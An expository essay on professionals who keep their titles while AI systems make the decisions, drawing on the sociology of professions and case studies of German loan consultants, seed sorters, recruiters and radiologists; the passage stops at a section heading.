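# Expert professions that keep their titles while AI makes the decisions: effects on purpose, status, oversight and politics

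## What professions are, and when a role becomes ceremonial

A profession, such as medicine or law, is an occupation whose members claim special knowledge and often have legal control over who may do the work. People go to professionals for judgements they cannot make themselves and usually cannot check afterwards, such as whether a lump is dangerous or whether a contract will hold up in court. AI systems now make many such judgements. In some workplaces the expert has left as a result, while in others the expert still has the title, signs the document and meets the client, but software determines what the document says.

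An expert who keeps the title while AI makes the decisions may still earn a good salary but stop seeing the point of the job. The public may believe that a doctor or an engineer has checked a decision when nobody has. A group that loses the respect it is used to may also take its grievance into politics. How serious these effects are depends on how much power the experts have actually lost, which varies a great deal between occupations. The ideas for judging that loss come mostly from sociologists who wrote before software could do much expert work.

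### How an occupation gains control of its work

In *Professionalism and the Future of Librarianship*, Abbott (1998) argues that a profession's position depends on the tie between the occupation and its tasks, which he had named "jurisdiction" in his 1988 book *The System of Professions*. A licence does not save an occupation when new knowledge transforms its work or when a neighbouring occupation takes part of that work away. Abbott rejects the earlier sociological view that occupations rose to professional standing by steps, starting with a training school and then adding an association, examinations, a licence and a code of ethics.

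Occupations win and lose jurisdictions by competing with one another. In the early twentieth century, American psychiatrists moved out of mental hospitals and took over outpatients whom neurologists had treated. Lawyers fought accountants over who could advise clients on the new income tax, and neither side had won when the dispute ended in the 1920s. Meanwhile, bankers' title insurance companies were taking over lawyers' business of guaranteeing who owned a property.

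Møller, Skovsgaard and de Vreese (2025), in *Reinforce, readjust, reclaim*, treat AI as a competitor for journalists' work, much like a rival occupation. They also describe Abbott's division of expert work into three stages, which he borrowed from medicine. In diagnosis the expert gathers information about the client's problem, in inference works towards a solution, and in treatment applies it. This division helps to explain how professionals can lose the central part of their job and keep the rest. An adviser can still collect the client's papers and deliver the answer after software has taken over the reasoning. The comparison with rival occupations is limited, however, because accountants who wanted the lawyers' tax work also wanted the clients and standing that came with it, whereas software can take over the tasks while the professionals keep their title.

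Abbott worried less about machines than about large organisations, such as hospital corporations, which outsiders often own. He pointed out that expertise has long been built into objects as well as held by people. His examples were printed forms, which have let clients avoid lawyers for centuries, and calculating machines, which have replaced human workers since the late nineteenth century. He thought these tools had affected only the most routine work, and that professionals often controlled them anyway. He made this assessment in a 1993 lecture, and the part about routine work no longer holds. He also expected heavy automation in librarianship to widen the distance between a small elite who maintain the algorithms and databases and a larger group who deal with clients.

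Eliot Freidson, whose 1970 book *Profession of Medicine* shaped the sociology of doctors, treated autonomy as the central feature of a profession. *The Professional Dominance Perspective, Revisited* (Wolinsky, 1988) quotes his definition of a profession as an occupation with a dominant place in the division of labour, one that "gains control over the determination of the substance of its own work". Doctors, for example, direct and evaluate nurses and technicians, who do not formally evaluate them in return. The public and the state must grant an occupation this autonomy. They do so once it has shown that its work is reliable and valuable, if they also believe that its members put service first, whether or not the members really do. American medicine received its grant around 1910, when the Flexner report exposed how far medical practice lagged behind medical knowledge and the organised profession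 promised to close the gap.

Susskind and Susskind (2018), in *The Future of the Professions*, call the same exchange a "grand bargain", in which society gives a profession exclusive rights to certain work and the profession looks after a body of practical expertise in return. They think the bargain is failing because most people cannot afford first-rate professionals and cannot see how they reach their conclusions. Freidson objected that autonomy lets a profession go lax in policing itself. According to *The Changing Character of the Medical Profession*, a review of his ideas, American physicians used their individual autonomy to frustrate the monitoring that society expected of them. So the human judgement that AI displaces was not always well supervised.

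Two features of Freidson's account matter for automation. First, a profession controls the content of its work, although it may not be free everywhere to set the terms, according to the encyclopedia article *Medical Personnel*. Insurers and hospital managers mostly put pressure on the terms, whereas an AI system that produces the diagnosis affects the content. Second, Freidson holds that autonomy belongs to the profession as a body. A salaried doctor who takes orders from a senior doctor has lost some freedom, but medicine as a whole has lost none. By the same reasoning, a profession whose leaders choose, test and correct the software might keep its authority even though ordinary practitioners can no longer depart from the machine's answer. If an outside supplier or a general manager controls the software, both the profession and its practitioners have lost that authority.

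### The prediction of deprofessionalization

In the 1960s many sociologists expected nearly every occupation to become a profession. Marie Haug responded in 1973 with the opposite hypothesis, "deprofessionalization", which held that professions would lose their monopoly of knowledge, their autonomy at work and their authority over clients. Haug (1988) examined whether it had held for doctors in *A Re-examination of the Hypothesis of Physician Deprofessionalization*.

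Haug's clearest evidence concerned doctors' authority over patients. Even her critics agreed that patients had begun to question what doctors told them. Doctors' autonomy had also shrunk in places. Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, now paid hospitals according to fixed categories of diagnosis that limited the length of stay it would cover, and outside reviewers judged whether admissions and discharges were appropriate. Doctors' monopoly of knowledge had held up better. Haug concluded that the evidence favoured her hypothesis but was too weak to establish it, and that nothing justified rejecting it. She wrote that the main unknown was the computer, and suggested looking again in about 2009.

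Freidson thought that computers would change little. In a 1984 passage that Wolinsky quotes, he argued that the members of each profession decide what goes into the machine and how, and that only they are equipped to interpret what comes out. This was a fair description of the databases and rule-based programs of the time, but it fits machine learning badly. *'Let Me Explain'* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes systems that infer statistical patterns from data with little or no involvement of the experts, who then often find the output opaque. Where that is so, Freidson's reply to Haug loses its main premise, though the profession may still have legal backing and public trust.

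### Four things an expert can lose

Part of the trouble in that debate was that "decline" stood for several changes at once. At least four need separate names:

- **Decision authority** is the power to settle an outcome, including the power to overrule a machine's answer.
- **Status** is the respect that others give a person because of their occupation.
- **Income** is what the work pays.
- **Purpose** is a worker's sense that their own effort and judgement make a difference that matters.

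American doctors' average annual income rose from $41,800 in 1970 to $119,500 in 1986, while insurers and reviewers were restricting their decisions. Wolinsky notes that it rose even after allowing for inflation, and he used the figures to argue against the claim that doctors were becoming ordinary wage labourers. The figures are evidence that doctors did not lose income, but they don't show who made the decisions, because an expert can be well paid and still have very little to decide.

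Authority over clients also differs from authority over the decision. Mayer and colleagues define expert authority as the right to issue decisions and expect clients to accept them. An expert who cannot alter a machine's decision may still persuade the client to accept it, and so keep some status with the client. That status can last a long time without decision authority, or it can collapse the first time a client asks for an exception the expert cannot grant.

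*How important is Autonomy to Professional Workers?*, a survey of public-sector doctors, nurses, teachers and social workers, found that they did not rate autonomy as more important than the general population did. This is a reason to doubt that losing autonomy would harm experts' sense of purpose more than other people's, although the survey does not show how people feel once they have lost it. Theories of meaningful work also include other sources of purpose, such as the good that the work does for others.

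### Why the form can outlive the work

Employers may keep paying for an expert's signature after software has taken over the decision, even though they seem to have no reason to. The best-known general explanation for this kind of persistence comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which distinguishes an organisation's formal structure (its chart of offices, positions and programmes) from what people in it do all day. It argues that much of this structure exists because outsiders expect it, whereas the usual theory was that it exists to coordinate the work. Laws, public opinion and the courts' ideas of negligence all prescribe what a proper hospital or school should contain. An organisation that complies gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, whether or not the prescribed parts do any good.

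Meyer and Rowan call these prescriptions "myths", meaning rules that people take for granted without measuring the results. Professions are among their first examples. Society expects, and the law often requires, that certain occupations do certain work "over and above any calculations of its efficiency". A doctor must treat a sick worker by accepted procedures, and whether the treatment succeeds matters less for the organisation's standing. Another example is the econometric forecast, which may reassure investors even if nobody reads it, and which managers can cite as proof of their prudence if a plan fails. A professional's signature on a machine's decision could likewise reassure outsiders and serve as proof of prudence.

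Rules of this kind often conflict with getting the work done. An organisation can cope with this conflict by letting its formal structure differ from what its staff actually do, which Meyer and Rowan call "decoupling". The organisation chart stays as outsiders expect it while the staff do whatever the situation requires. Close inspection would expose the gap, so managers and outside bodies inspect lightly or only for show, and everybody assumes that everybody else is competent and acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan do not regard this as fraud. They point out that such confidence can motivate people to make a real effort, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society well or badly.

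Meyer and Rowan's 1977 paper describes a gap between an organisation's formal structure and its actual work. Professionals then did the work, and schools and hospitals asked teachers and doctors few questions about it. When software makes the decisions, it takes over that work, and the professional's title becomes part of the formal structure. This is a natural extension of the argument, but the original is theoretical, and the paper ends with a list of studies that might test it. The argument gives a reason why an organisation might keep an expert who decides nothing, but it cannot establish that a particular expert decides nothing. Meyer and Rowan do indicate where to look, because they expect ceremony to matter most where outsiders find the output hard to judge, and efficiency to matter most where customers can judge the product easily.

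### Replaced, assisted, or kept in title only

Most writing on automation considers two outcomes. Susskind and Susskind describe one future in which technology helps professionals do their traditional work more efficiently and another in which it takes over that work. They expect the two to exist side by side until the second comes to dominate. Experts still make the decisions in the first future, but in the second they no longer take part in the tasks that technology has taken over.

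Experts can also keep their jobs but lose the power to decide. Mayer and colleagues studied workers who could no longer overrule an AI system's decisions but were still responsible for presenting them to clients. A single job can mix all of these arrangements. Software might handle the simple cases alone, draft an opinion on harder ones, and in some cases issue a binding answer that the expert then has to announce. It therefore makes more sense to classify tasks than whole occupations.

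A role is ceremonial, in the sense used from here on, when an organisation or a law keeps its title, signature or presence although its holder rarely or never changes the outcome. The word is no insult to the holder, who may work hard and be good with clients. Three questions help to decide whether it applies:

1. Can the person change the outcome?
2. How often do they?
3. What would differ if they were absent?

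A formal right to object does not settle the first question. A reviewer who has forty seconds per case, no access to the evidence and a manager who queries every disagreement has little power to use that right. For the second question, the usual measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which a human decision replaces the AI's. The third question concerns the decisions themselves. If the law requires a signature, the signatory is indispensable in the sense that the document would not be valid without one, but makes no difference to what it says if any other licensed person would have signed the same text.

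The override rate alone is not enough to judge whether a professional's review catches errors, although many organisations could calculate it. Suppose a city employs an engineer to approve designs for small footbridges drawn up by software. In a year she approves 998 unaltered and changes two, an override rate of 0.2 per cent. Perhaps the software made exactly two mistakes, one of which would have brought a bridge down, and she found both and approved the rest because they were right. Perhaps it made forty mistakes and she noticed only two, in which case the city has mostly nominal oversight, a review that exists on paper but lets errors through. Or perhaps it made no mistakes, and she moved two handrails as a matter of preference.

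All three engineers rarely change the outcome, so the definition, read literally, would make all three roles ceremonial. But only the first prevented a bridge from collapsing, so her role is not ceremonial in any useful sense. The city can't tell from its engineer's override rate which of the three it employs. It would need to know how many faulty designs she approved and how much harm they could do.

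## Loan consultants, seed sorters and recruiters who could not overrule the AI

In 2017 a large German bank took the power to refuse loans away from its loan consultants and gave it to an AI system, whose decisions they could not change or reject. The consultants kept their title and still met customers, but had to tell them what the system had decided.

*What Do I Do in a World of Artificial Intelligence?* (Strich, Mayer and Fiedler, 2021) describes how this changed the consultants' view of their work. It calls the bank "Main Finance" and the system "CleverLoan" to conceal their identities. Main Finance is a group of about 900 institutions with roughly 135,000 employees. CleverLoan handled the bank's loans of up to 100,000 dollars to private customers, who mostly borrowed without security for home improvements, holidays or cars. The supplier, a German IT company, had earlier provided a tool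 whose recommendations consultants could adjust or ignore. The version launched in 2017 decided both whether to lend and on what terms.

### One application before and after 2017

Strich and colleagues illustrate the change with a customer, Tim, who wants $80,000 to renovate his house, and a consultant, Sarah, who has known him for years, both privately and through the bank. Under the old procedure, Tim visits Sarah's office and explains why he needs the money and what else he owes. She decides he can have the loan and gives him a list of documents to bring. Two weeks later she goes through them and notices that he sometimes overdraws his account and still owes money to another bank. She approves the loan anyway because she knows him, and she sets the terms. An internal department verifies the information, Tim signs the contract the following week, and the money arrives five days after that.

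Under the new procedure, Sarah types Tim's details into CleverLoan while he sits with her, including his age, profession, nationality and marital status. The system checks outside databases, including SCHUFA, a private German register of credit histories, and displays a rejection within a few minutes. Sarah uses a guideline it generates to explain that Tim's debts are too high and that he should reapply once he has repaid them. Tim offers to pay a higher interest rate. Sarah used to set the rate herself, but now she has to turn him down. If CleverLoan had approved the loan, he would have received the money that day.

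In Abbott's terms, Sarah still does the diagnosis and the treatment, but the software now does the inference in between, and she cannot find out how. European law requires the algorithms to be verifiable, but only a few people at the supplier know them, and the supplier does not share them even with the bank's managers.

People at the supplier still made some judgements about lending policy. CleverLoan revised its criteria as it gathered data on repayments. After the refugee crisis of 2015, the data indicated that people who had recently moved to Germany were more likely to default. Once the supplier's management board had given the required approval, the system began to refuse everyone who had lived there for less than six months. Neither the consultants nor their superiors controlled the software, so the consultants also lacked the collective authority that Freidson described.

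### The bank's reasons and the evidence for them

Main Finance made the change because four problems were reducing its profits from small loans. Customers were leaving for online banks, which offered cheaper loans and processed applications in days instead of weeks. Earlier automation had left the bank with more reception and service-desk staff than it needed, and it did not want to dismiss them. At the same time, it struggled to find qualified loan consultants. Many borrowers were also defaulting, which the bank blamed on consultants' inconsistent and subjective judgements.

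Strich and colleagues report that with CleverLoan, decisions became immediate, service staff could move into loan consulting, fewer borrowers defaulted and profitability rose. The paper gives no figures for these gains, which makes the claim about defaults hard to interpret, because a lender can reduce defaults by refusing more people. To judge whether CleverLoan chose borrowers better than the consultants had, readers would also need to know how many of the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

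*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) provides firmer evidence from car lending. It reports an experiment that randomly assigned 140,000 applications to human or machine underwriting.

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend and on what terms. *Rise of the Machines* found that loans underwritten by a machine earned 10.2 per cent more profit and had a 6.8 per cent lower incidence of default than those underwritten by people. People did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but worse on risky and complicated ones, where one might expect an expert to be most useful. The machine's loans also carried higher interest rates, so part of the lender's gain probably came from borrowers paying more.

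Consistency matters for fairness too. When the United States passed its fair-lending laws about fifty years ago, individual loan officers decided who got a loan and at what price, and many people saw this discretion as a potential source of discrimination, according to *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025). Letting lenders overrule a model can bring the problem back. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites evidence that most of their overrides are either no better than random or favour groups that already have an advantage. Sarah's loan to Tim complicates the case for restoring her discretion, because a stranger with the same overdrafts might not have got the money. Yet a consistent rule can also be harsh. CleverLoan's residence criterion shut out every recent arrival in Germany, including those who would have repaid, and no consultant could make an exception.

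### A demotion for some and a promotion for others

Strich and colleagues interviewed 64 people in 2019, of whom 39 were loan consultants, 14 were managers at the bank and 11 worked for the supplier. They also attended meetings and read internal reports. They found that the consultants held opposite views of CleverLoan, depending mainly on whether they had worked as loan consultants before it arrived.

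The loan consultants had needed special training and long experience to qualify, and only certified consultants could grant loans. They had thought of themselves as "creative artists" and "problem solvers", and one compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor, someone people could always go to for advice. Most now felt the system had reduced them to data entry assistants. One said anyone could do what was left of the job, and that this was not good for self-esteem. Another thought the bank's board now valued IT consultants more highly, and that loan consultants were "less respected than before".

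Many of the newcomers had come from the service desk or reception, where they greeted customers and filled in transfer forms. Others were new recruits, who had to meet far lower requirements than the incumbents once had. None of them would have qualified as loan consultants without CleverLoan, and they credited it with their promotion. One former service employee was glad to leave the decision to the system, because "you can't actually make mistakes". Newcomers and incumbents had the same job description and did the same tasks.

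The same work felt like a loss or a gain depending on what people had done before. CleverLoan gave neither group authority over decisions, but the newcomers gained a respected title, while the incumbents lost authority and standing. The newcomers' promotion was part of the incumbents' loss, because the title no longer marked a rare skill. Incomes may have changed less. Strich and colleagues report no wages, but they note that German labour law often prevents employers from dismissing staff or cutting their pay when technology takes over their tasks. Easier entry to the job could still affect its pay over time.

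In *When artificial intelligence puts the question of meaning to loan consultants*, the University of Passau's summary of the study, Fiedler calls the potential for influence one of the most fundamental human needs. This view is complicated by the newcomers, who were content without any influence over the loans. This may be because they had never had any, or because guiding a customer through the process was enough for them.

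Interviews suit this question because they can show what a change means to people and why they act as they do, and consultants may tell a researcher things they would hide from a manager. Interviews are much weaker evidence of how common a feeling is. Strich and colleagues write of "most" incumbents but do not report how many of the 39 consultants belonged to each group. They also gathered people's views only once, about two years after the change, so the incumbents were describing their old job from memory and may have made it sound grander than it was. Any consultants who had resigned in disgust were no longer there to interview, and the newcomers' satisfaction may fade once the promotion is no longer new. The consultants perceived a loss of status, but the researchers did not ask customers whether they respected the consultants less.

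### Ways around the system

Some incumbents began advising customers before they asked, because CleverLoan alerted them when a customer missed a payment or applied for a loan elsewhere. After one such alert, a consultant invited a customer in and persuaded them to combine existing debts in a new loan from Main Finance. Incumbents also spent more time selling savings plans, investments and other products that CleverLoan suggested. Both activities required skill, but they moved the job from judging loans towards selling, and the study does not establish whether customers were better off. The incumbents stressed how much more they knew than the newcomers, who would be "helpless", one said, if the system went offline.

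The fourth was to cheat, which some incumbents did by working out which entries mattered and altering them. CleverLoan did not always check how long an applicant had lived in Germany, so a consultant could change one year to two, which might turn a rejection into an approval. One consultant said this might happen when a customer seemed nice, and perhaps also, subconsciously, "to get back a certain capability".

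These consultants had no official power to override CleverLoan, but they had found an unofficial way to do so. An official override rate of zero would therefore have been misleading, and nobody outside the supplier could have known the true rate. The supplier used software to detect suspicious patterns of entries. The supplier's former chief executive said it usually let a single consultant's manipulations pass but stepped in when it found a cluster of them in one branch. The bank, not the supplier, bore any losses.

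Falsifying an entry for a likeable customer restores the favouritism that the bank had wanted to remove, but it can also reveal the system's mistakes. *How AI is changing occupational roles, skills, and career paths* (2025), a profile of Mayer by LMU, the Munich university where she now works, describes a banking project in which loan officers manipulated the inputs of an AI system. Their attempts exposed incorrect outputs, which the company then corrected using the employees' expertise. The profile does not give the number of errors, or of manipulated applications that deserved rejection, but it is evidence that experts without formal authority sometimes noticed errors that the system's owners had missed.

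Newcomers were less likely to provide such a check. To cope with their new role, they referred dissatisfied customers to the system, followed its guideline closely and asked the supplier questions over live chat, which let them avoid showing colleagues what they did not know. Strich and colleagues warn that errors may go undetected when staff lack the knowledge to question a decision. If so, the bank would lose its informal check as the incumbents retired, and complaints about the job might die down at the same time.

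### Explaining a decision that somebody else did not make either

Mayer and colleagues compared how experts in three workplaces presented AI decisions to their clients, who were customers in one case and coworkers in the other two. A new loan consultant could show a rejected customer the screen and end the discussion there, but an established consultant who wanted to be seen as an expert had a harder task. The three researchers had each been studying one of the workplaces, and they noticed the common problem when they discussed their cases.

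| Workplace | Experts and clients | Period of fieldwork | Days of observation | Interviews and informal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German bank, about 135,000 employees | Loan consultants and customers | January 2019 to January 2025 | About 31 | 70 |
| Biotechnology company, about 3,000 employees | Seed sorters and supply chain managers | March 2021 to April 2023 | About 170 | 23 |
| Consumer goods company, over 200,000 employees | Recruiters and senior managers | October 2018 to April 2022 | About 180 | 46 |

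The bank's 70 were 55 consultants and 15 customers, and the seed company's 23 were 15 sorters and 8 managers. The paper's total for the recruitment department is 46, but its breakdown of 35 recruiters and 21 senior managers adds up to 56. The bank resembles Main Finance in size and in the year of the change, and Mayer worked on both studies, but neither paper identifies them as the same bank. The evidence may overlap, so the two studies should not count as independent confirmations.

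At the bank, the AI tool produced a page of bullet points with the reasons for each rejection. Consultants often found these reasons baffling. One could not understand why the tool had cited an "unstable financial situation" in refusing an applicant with an above-average income and no debts. Many responded by *masking*, which means hiding the AI's output and presenting the decision in terms of their own expertise. They kept the screen turned away from the customer and gave their own reasons, some of which they made up. One consultant found it convenient to blame inflation or currency markets for a new income threshold, since the customer could not tell whether this was true.

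The researchers watched a consultant tell a customer that his application had failed because of a problematic credit history. The customer replied that he had no outstanding debts, but the consultant insisted that there must be a negative entry he did not know about. The customer gave up, calling this "weird". A customer in this position may look for an entry that does not exist, and he cannot correct or contest the real reason because nobody has told him what it is.

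The consultants masked the output because they feared becoming redundant. If customers learned that the job consisted of typing in their details, they might do it themselves online. The consultants had little reason to stop, because a customer typically applied for a loan once or a few times over several years, deferred to the consultant as the expert, and took any doubts to another bank. But masking may have helped weaken the standing it was meant to protect. By the last field visit in 2025, a manager worried that customers would see no value in a bank with branches and personal advisers if the technology seemed to do everything.

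### How the seed sorters recovered

The seed sorters used to judge a batch by rubbing the seeds in their hands and looking at them closely. They then chose among 150 sorting parameters, such as colour and shape, and told supply chain managers about any defects so the managers could decide which buyer should get the seed. In 2017 the company's board decided to invest in machines that combined X-ray, chlorophyll and light-based imaging with a model trained to recognise good seed. The machines sorted each seed immediately after evaluating it, so nobody had time to intervene. The sorters now switched the machines on and off, loaded them and cleaned the floor.

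When managers asked why a machine had rejected so much of a batch, sorters looked for a visible defect and blamed that. One admitted to naming colour or size even when the model had rejected the seed for some other reason. The managers complained in meetings that "colour" was too vague to help them decide where to send the seed.

Meanwhile the sorters, who spent their days beside the machines, began to notice recurring features in the images. They discussed among themselves what each might mean for the growing plant, such as slow or uneven emergence. They then began showing managers the images and relating them to the climate and needs of particular buyers. Mayer and colleagues call this *enhancing*, because the experts added knowledge that the AI's output did not contain. Weekly meetings followed. The sorters ran small research projects to compare features in the images with results in the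 field, and taught supply chain staff how to read the images. Managers came to consult them whenever they had doubts about a batch.

The sorters regained authority over clients but not over the sorting, which the machines still did. Their role was still far from ceremonial, since one sorter said they were responsible for validating the models when buyers complained. That is a form of oversight, though the paper does not report how many faults they found. Some of the praise for their explanations should be treated with caution, because managers used the explanations to reject buyers' complaints and refuse refunds, and an explanation can serve that purpose whether or not it is correct.

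### Recruiters who let the scores speak

The recruiters started from a weaker position. They selected candidates for interview from CVs, test scores and motivation letters, and then briefed senior managers for ten minutes before each interview. The managers thought they were better than the recruiters at judging who would succeed in their departments, and complained that poor candidates were wasting their time. The recruiters' appraisals depended on how many of their candidates passed the interview.

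In mid-2018 the company introduced an AI tool that predicted candidates' suitability from personality traits associated with employees' performance. Recruiters no longer saw the CVs or letters, and clicked a button to reject everyone below a preset threshold. Senior managers still made the hiring decisions, so the tool took over only the recruiters' judgement.

Unlike the other two groups, the recruiters welcomed the tool. They practised *showcasing*, which means displaying the AI's output prominently and leaving their own opinions out of the explanation. They put personality scores and word clouds into their presentations, although one recruiter had "no clue" why the word cloud contained the traits it did. Managers who had dismissed the recruiters' opinions were at first impressed by the data.

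By 2019 the managers were asking what the numbers meant. One wanted to know whether a personality score of 59 was good or bad and, when told it was low, asked why. The recruiters then spent four months working with the AI's developers on *calibrating*, or adjusting the output until it needed little explanation. They wrote a description for each score. The new report plotted every candidate against high- and low-performing employees, highlighted unusually strong or weak traits, and suggested interview questions about them.

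Managers welcomed the new reports. They asked candidates about their low scores, and one manager who doubted a candidate's motivation still argued for hiring her, partly because her AI score was the highest. Recruiters felt that they could finally influence people who had ignored them. But much of the seemingly neutral data depended on the recruiters' own choices, including which employees to use as the benchmark. The recruiters concealed these choices, which made the report more credible but denied them credit for their part in it. One said their dream was to "let the tool speak for itself". Mayer and colleagues suspect that this will erode the recruiters' authority in the long run, but their fieldwork ended before they could find out. The study also does not establish whether the tool chose better candidates than the recruiters had.

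### Why the outcomes differed

Mayer and colleagues explain the differences by whether clients regarded the expertise as special and how often experts dealt with the same clients. Clients of the bank and the seed company regarded it as special, so the experts there saw the AI as a threat and hid it. The recruiters' clients did not, so the recruiters had less to protect and showed the AI to clients. Repeated contact determined whether experts could improve. The sorters and recruiters kept hearing complaints from the same people and changed their explanations, whereas the consultants seldom saw a customer twice.

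The explanation fits all three cases, but three cases are too few to separate the effect of these two features from that of other differences between the workplaces. The sorters' clients were colleagues who could not take their business elsewhere. The sorters could also check what they said against the seed and images in front of them, and against buyers' reports of how the seed performed. One sorter sometimes disagreed with a machine, then heard from buyers that the seed was good and concluded that the model was the better judge. A loan consultant rarely gets such feedback on a rejection, because nobody learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Even a consultant who met the same customers every week might have struggled to learn which parts of their data had led to the AI's decisions.

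This study is stronger evidence of behaviour than interviews alone because the researchers spent long periods watching experts explain decisions and seeing how clients reacted. They observed the bank least of the three cases, for 31 days over six years, so the fieldwork there is better evidence that consultants invented reasons than of how often they did.

### A lender that gave people the final say again

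None of these experts regained the power to overrule the AI, but Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese small-business lender that restored it to loan officers. Loan officers made the company's lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021. Regulators' cap on interest rates then made it harder for the system to offset high risk with a high rate, and it rejected so many applicants that the business could not grow as the company wished. In mid-2023 the company gave the final decision to newly hired loan officers, who read the AI's recommendation, meet the applicant online for about half an hour, and set the amount, rate and term.

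The officers often overruled the AI, which had recommended rejecting 61 per cent of the loans they approved in 2024. Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the approved loans with an estimate of what the AI's recommended terms would have earned. On average the officers' decisions reduced profit by about 0.5 per cent of the amount lent, and the median effect was close to zero. So frequent overrides do not prove useful judgement. But the comparison leaves out applications that the officers refused, and profit per loan does not capture the growth that the company brought the officers back to achieve.

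How much officers added also varied widely around the average. They added more when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as whether a borrower's family would help with repayments or what lay behind a lawsuit. They added less when they had personal connections to the borrower, were trying to meet weekly targets, were tired or had a complex case. Sarah's long acquaintance with Tim, which she had no way to enter into CleverLoan, could have helped her judge his reliability or made her too lenient.

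## Radiologists: a profession often said to be ceremonial

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images, are a standard example in arguments about AI and jobs. They still decide what a scan shows. AI has gained authority mainly over which scans they see first and, in a large Swedish trial of breast screening, over how many of them look at each one. In early 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a podcast interview that AI had taken over the core of their work, freeing them to concentrate on its human side. That would put them in much the same position as the German loan consultants, who met the customer and announced a decision they could not change. Radiology Business called Amodei's claim false in *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace radiologists* (2026), and radiologists roundly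 criticised it.

### Hinton's prediction and the jobs that followed

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a 2016 machine learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He compared a radiologist to the coyote that has already gone over the edge of the cliff but hasn't yet looked down. He thought it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

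Joshua Gans, an economist who was there, distinguishes between Hinton's forecast, that AI would perform the diagnostic task without human help, and his advice that hospitals stop training radiologists. The forecast was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on many things outside it. The New Republic's writer, a junior doctor, knew at least a few people who had chosen other careers because of such predictions. In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he expected radiologists to work with AI.

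The ten-year period in Hinton's prediction ended in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 per cent over the decade. One recruitment platform counted 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology employment to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3 per cent across all occupations.

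Rising demand explains much of this. Americans have grown older, more of them have health insurance, and AI tools have made some imaging cheaper and faster, so doctors order more of it. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25 per cent between 2018 and early 2025. Radiologists also advise colleagues, and some carry out procedures on patients. They can spend more time on this work if software speeds up their reading.

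The figures are good evidence against Hinton's advice, which would have made the shortage worse, but poor evidence about who makes the decisions. Medicare and Medicaid, the two large American public insurance schemes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician performs the final read, so hospitals would need to hire radiologists even if all they did was sign the reports. Finding out whether they do more than that requires looking at how they read scans.

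### How a radiologist reads a scan, and where AI comes in

The patient's doctor orders a scan, a technologist takes the images, and they join a queue on the radiologist's workstation. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) describes how a chest radiologist then looks for lung cancer on a CT scan, which shows the chest in thin slices.

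The radiologist scrolls through slices five millimetres thick, then one millimetre thick, searching for nodules, which appear as small white circles. A scan may contain hundreds of white circles that are only normal tissue or bone, so she follows each doubtful one through the neighbouring slices, because a blood vessel continues from one slice to the next while a nodule ends abruptly. She measures each nodule, compares it with earlier scans to see whether it has grown, and considers the patient's age, symptoms and medical history. Then she writes a report for the doctor who asked for the scan, or requests more images if she cannot decide.

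AI can enter this process at four points. The first is the queue, where software examines each new scan and moves the urgent ones to the front. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a trial at four stroke centres, where a system detected blocked arteries in the brain and alerted the team through group messaging. Doctors began removing the clots about 11 minutes sooner. The order of the queue can matter a great deal to a stroke patient, but a radiologist still reads the scans at the back.

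Software can also mark or measure what it finds in the images. A tool at the Mayo Clinic saves one radiologist 15 to 30 minutes each time she examines a kidney image, according to The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025). But detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because they have to find and verify every detection, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz points out in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026).

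More recent products draft some or all of the report. Some systems can also read an image without a doctor checking the result. Sánchez describes a trial of one such system, which looked for retinal damage in 900 people with diabetes. It correctly identified 87.2 per cent of those who had the damage and 90.7 per cent of those who did not. However, that system is for eye medicine, and the AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor instead of working alone.

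### What radiologists did when the AI disagreed

Lebovitz and colleagues spent ten months from January 2019 at a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. They watched 40 radiologists in three departments make over 1,000 diagnoses. Each department had an AI tool that gave answers without reasons. The radiologists had to form their own judgement before they looked at the AI's answer, and in all three departments the two usually differed.

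The chest radiologists took disagreements with the tool seriously. They zoomed in on each area it had marked, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist, seeing three marks he had not expected, rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the tool broke down during another case, the radiologist put the scan aside, called the technician, and reluctantly wrote her report without the tool.

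Breast radiologists evaluated more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each, on average. Their AI tool marked many areas they had already judged harmless, which they generally dismissed after a brief look. One said the tool was "actually just another step for me to do". In the children's department, radiologists estimated the maturity of children's bones by comparing an X-ray of the hand with pictures in a textbook. The AI's estimate appeared automatically in the draft report. It roughly matched the radiologist's in about a third of cases, and staff could only guess which bones it had relied on. Lebovitz and colleagues describe the use of AI in these two departments as "unengaged", meaning radiologists either ignored the output or accepted it without much reflection.

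In the breast department, the software's role was closer to ceremonial than the radiologists' was. They opened its results for each patient, as the procedure required, but rarely changed anything because of them. It is unclear whether they should have relied on it more. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back because of an area the AI had left unmarked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged it benign. Without long-term records of the patients' health, the researchers could not tell how often following the AI would have spared someone a test or missed a cancer. They also studied only one hospital, with the tools of 2019.

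### An experiment on 227 radiologists

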